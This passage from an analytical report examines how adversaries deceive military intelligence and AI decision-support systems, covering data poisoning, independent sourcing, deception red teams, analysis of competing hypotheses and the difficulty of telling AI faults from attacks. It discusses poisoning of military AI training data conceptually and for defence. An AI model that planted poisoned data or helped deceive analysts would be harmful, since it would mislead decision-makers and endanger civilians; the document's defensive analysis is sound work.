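Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship once they learned how the analyst had produced the report. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted a check sooner. But this is one case of error, and no public trial seems to have tested whether such labels make analysts harder to deceive.

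Records also help engineers recover from poisoned data. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) recommends vetting the data that enters decision-support systems, and clearly separating training periods from operational use so that staff can isolate poisoned data. For example, engineers who know that a bad batch arrived in March can go back to February's model. The legal scholar Samuel White points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data can be impossible to remove fully once a model has learned from it, so engineers without that record may have to start again. Kunertova's advice is sensible, but she doesn't test it.

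### Sources the target can't control together

Suppose each of an analyst's three sources has a 10% chance of being controlled by the target. If those chances are independent, the chance that the target controls all three is 0.1%. If one ministry runs all three, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single source.

An analyst can judge how vulnerable she is to planted information by asking what the target would have to do to make all her sources wrong at once. A ship's crew can easily lie about its cargo and position, but to make a radar satellite confirm the false position, it would have to put something the size of a ship there.

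Comparing independent sources has worked in practice, as when a radar image exposed the tanker Skipper's false position. In the laboratory, removing copied reports made a language model accept fewer false claims, but it didn't help when separate sources had agreed on a lie. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026) recommends that defence organisations have tools to verify and triangulate information. But even independent sources mainly help to establish facts, and they wouldn't have revealed the purpose of the American decoy bombers over the Pacific.

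Decision-support systems also make it harder to keep sources apart, because their need for more data encourages armies to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information, as Probasco and Bresnick point out. Analysts could limit the danger by running each assessment twice, the second time without any source the target could control. If the estimated chance of attack is 5% with those sources and 30% without them, the reassurance is coming from sources the target could control. This check only works if the software has recorded which source each claim came from.

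### Collection the target doesn't expect

A target can fake only what it thinks somebody might see. In 1998, India knew when American satellites would pass over its test site, so its crews could avoid being seen at work. Suppose crews work in the open for 6 hours a day. A satellite that always passes during the other 18 hours never catches them. If the observer instead sends aircraft at random times, each flight has a 25% chance of catching them, and ten flights have a 94% chance of doing so at least once.

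Analysts can also check the sources a target knows about against one it doesn't. If a monitored radio network sounds calm while a secret source reports alarm, the calm may be planted. MI5 had a similar check on its double agents because Britain was secretly reading German messages.

The evidence for secret collection comes from historical cases, which also show its drawbacks. Acting on a secret source can reveal it, as when the United States protested to India in 1995. Keeping the source secret can leave others unconvinced, as when the United States warned about Ukraine in 2022.

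Kunertova recommends that NATO also hide the workings of its sensitive AI systems from adversaries, while preserving its own ability to distinguish foreign interference from a technical fault. Preserving that ability may be difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that the opacity of AI systems already limits how reliably anyone can evaluate them.

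### Probes, red teams and people on the ground

Probing a target to see how it reacts has worked on simulated computer intruders and, by one soldier's account, in a trench at Pokrovsk. But in a crisis between two armies, a probe could look like the start of an attack.

An intelligence service can also test itself with a deception red team, a group that tries to fool its own side's analysts and software. Kunertova recommends regular data-poisoning drills with industry, and exercises with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without slowing down too much. The RAID games and the NATO deepfake exercise had some of these features, but neither measured whether practice made anyone harder to deceive.

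A service could measure how well its staff detect planted information by slipping known fakes into its incoming reports. If staff caught 30 of 50 fakes, their true detection rate would probably be between 45% and 74%. The service would also have to count the true reports they rejected, and remove every fake before anyone acted on it. The result would apply only to the kinds of deception the red team had thought of.

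Human sources can report a private conversation or a leader's doubts, which satellites cannot photograph. Nobody has tested them in a controlled trial, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Their historical record is mixed. Shin Bet's source in Gaza was wrong about the timing of the attack by only days, but nearly everything Germany heard from its spies in Britain came from MI5.

Human checks also matter. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of military command and control, recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work when systems fail.

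### Treating deception as a hypothesis

Richards Heuer, who wrote about preconceptions for the CIA's study of deception, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and marks which hypotheses it is consistent with. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, she checks how much her conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.

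Here is a simplified version for the neighbour that holds an exercise near the border. It leaves out the possibility of a bluff, which a real table should include.

| Evidence | Attack, with no planted messages | Routine exercise | We are being deceived: attack behind planted calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercise near the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Calm radio traffic | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
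| Blood supplies moved to the border | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Items against the hypothesis | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Listing deception as a hypothesis makes the analyst notice that calm radio traffic doesn't rule out an attack. But the deception hypothesis will nearly always do well in such a table, because a deceiver could have planted almost any reassuring evidence. Before the blood supplies moved, it and the routine-exercise hypothesis both scored zero.

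Bayes' rule can distinguish a concealed attack from a routine exercise. Suppose the 2% prior chance of attack is split equally between attacks with and without planted messages, and each observation has the same probabilities as in the earlier examples. After the exercise and one calm message, the chance of a routine exercise is about 96% and that of a concealed attack is 3.5%. A peaceful state would rarely move its blood supplies, so once they move, the chance of a concealed attack rises to 64% and that of a routine exercise falls to 22%.

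Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also make the general point, in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. The matrix also encourages analysts to assess each item of evidence separately, so ten calm messages from one script could fill ten rows and count ten times against an attack.

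### What trials of the method found

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) appears in the US government's 2009 guide to analytic techniques and a 2013 British Ministry of Defence handbook. Dhami and colleagues call its popularity surprising, given how little research has tested it. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts judged which of several groups a person belonged to, using the size of each group and how common certain traits were in it.

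The analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) didn't follow all its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Analysts using ACH were also less likely to take account of how large each group was. They gave probabilities that were less coherent than the control group's and marginally less accurate, but they were better at judging which information was useful.

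Later work was no more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that in an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 participants judged cases in which the reliability of the sources varied, which is closer to an analyst's real problem. The ACH group did no better than people given no method, and gave weight to evidence without properly considering how likely it would be under the other hypothesis.

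These trials give good reason to doubt that ACH improves probability estimates. They don't settle whether it helps against deception, because the puzzles had no opponent and the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Listing "we are being deceived" as a hypothesis may help an analyst who wouldn't otherwise have considered it, but that benefit remains untested.

A statistical method did better in the experiment with the 50 analysts. When the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across the group, the average error fell by 61%. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it wouldn't help if all 50 had read the same planted report.

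### The cost of suspicion

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 2% are planted. A detector catches 90% of the planted reports but also flags 10% of the true ones:

| | Planted | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |

Only about 16% of the flagged reports are planted. For half of them to be planted, the detector would have to flag fewer than 2% of true reports. The detector is still useful, because only 0.2% of the reports it passes are planted, but an agency that deleted every flagged report would lose more than five true reports for each planted one.

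The true reports lost when flagged reports are deleted may also be the most important ones. A surprise attack doesn't fit the usual pattern, so a detector that looks for odd reports will flag many true warnings. If 50 of the true reports are warnings and the detector flags 40% of those warnings, deleting the flagged reports would remove 20 warnings.

It would be better to check the flagged reports. A second test with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the detector's, would leave 162 planted reports and 98 true ones still flagged, so 62% would be planted. At an hour per report, the second test would take 1,160 hours. An agency without the time might check only the reports that would change a decision if true.

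A deceiver may want the observer to distrust everything. A country planning an attack could plant crude false warnings and let the other side catch them, so that the next true warning looks like another fake. The deceiver might not need to plant anything. In 1941, Stalin received many accurate warnings that Germany was about to invade, and dismissed several as British attempts to draw him into the war. The Israeli officer who thought Hamas was posing made a similar mistake.

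Suspicion does less damage when it is specific. An analyst who suspects one radio network, because the target knows it is insecure, can discount that network and still believe a spy unconnected to it. If she trusts no source at all, she is left with her prior belief, which Magruder's principle advises a deceiver to exploit.

### When a deception gets through

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which the British foreign ministry sponsored, examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. The findings, which RAND summarises in *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, come from five scenarios, so they are judgements about what could happen.

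The study finds that AI systems can weaken a country's credibility just by seeming vulnerable. If allies think British software is easy to fool, they may discount a British warning even when it is right. The study also finds that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first or takes the offensive, and that nuclear forces could become involved by accident where they share communications with conventional forces.

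RAND's most persuasive finding concerns trust and attribution. AI systems sometimes fail on their own, and a government may not be able to tell a fault from an attack. Suppose a system fails seriously on 1 day in 1,000 without interference, and an attack would cause such a failure half the time. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, a failure is about 5% likely to be an attack. In a crisis, when that chance is 1 in 100, the figure rises to about 83%. A government that exaggerates its rival's hostility will therefore blame the rival for many ordinary faults when a mistake could do the most harm. RAND adds that attribution gets harder as non-state groups learn to attack AI.

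Kunertova also found that interference is hard to distinguish from malfunction. Her study, funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, drew on published research, interviews with experts, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and imagined futures. Its agreement with RAND gives the finding some support, but both studies report expert opinion, and the experts may have read the same literature.

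The workshop discussed an attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. Participants thought that escalation would depend on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether the weapons used AI. They accepted that speed and opacity could still cause accidental escalation. The experts also considered people the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, followed by its data and algorithms, and then computing power.

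Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences are greater when commanders depend on it. White's Articles of War essay instead contrasts data poisoning with traditional sabotage. Sabotaged fuel stops one vehicle soon after the tampering, while poisoned data can go unnoticed for years and spread to other users. Both may be right, since hackers were already corrupting shared data before armies adopted AI.

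### Harm to civilians

Probasco and Bresnick argue that an army that poisons data to fool an enemy's targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian deaths and escalation. White thinks the damage could reach medical and humanitarian systems, because civilian and military organisations reuse the same data. For example, a navy might falsify ship positions to mislead an enemy, and a coastguard using the same feed could send a lifeboat to the wrong place.

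These claims are arguments about what could happen. Probasco and Bresnick cite the near-boarding of the Chinese ship as an example of the risk of combining sources. No public account of that case, or of the school strike in Minab, involves planted data. But the strike shows that a wrong entry in a target database can contribute to many civilian deaths, and a planted entry could do the same.

Suspicion can also hurt civilians. Suppose a region has 1,000 real schools and the enemy disguises 5 military sites as schools. An army that discovers the trick and stops trusting the "school" label would doubt 1,000 true entries to catch 5 false ones.

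The law offers only partial protection. White explains that the law of armed conflict covers poisoning during a war, but that most poisoning would happen beforehand, when that law doesn't yet apply. Once fighting begins, an attacking army must still take precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse a failure to verify targets by citing a lack of time that it created itself.

### Which remedy should come first

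Some experts prioritise machine defences. Kunertova wants NATO to fund defences that continuously search for signs of deception, and War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing. RAND supports making AI more robust but says governments shouldn't treat the problem as purely technical. It also recommends fallback systems, reviews after incidents and ways for rivals to communicate in a crisis. Machine defences have the most experimental support, but they can't help when the target's trucks are real and only their purpose is hidden.

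Others would spend more on human sources, as some former Israeli officials have urged since 2023, though recruiting one close to a foreign leader can take years.

A third group wants armies to rely less on automated judgements, especially about what an enemy intends. Their case is strong because inferring intent requires assumptions, but people have to make such assumptions too, and in the RAID games the experts recognised no more feints than the software did. People can, however, add knowledge that the software lacks, such as whether the target knew that somebody was listening.

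Policy is moving towards more automation. According to Ynet, the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 aims to make AI available to about 3 million military and civilian staff and to remove obstacles to its use. Supporters can reasonably argue that people also die when analysis is slow. But checking may require fewer people than the pace suggests. If Maven processes 5,000 targets a day, a ten-minute human check of each would take about 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. That is five times the team of 20 that did the targeting work in 2022, but only about a twentieth of the 2,000 people who did it in 2003. In ten minutes, a checker can ask who supplied the data and whether a second source could be wrong for the same reason, but can rarely work out what an enemy intends.
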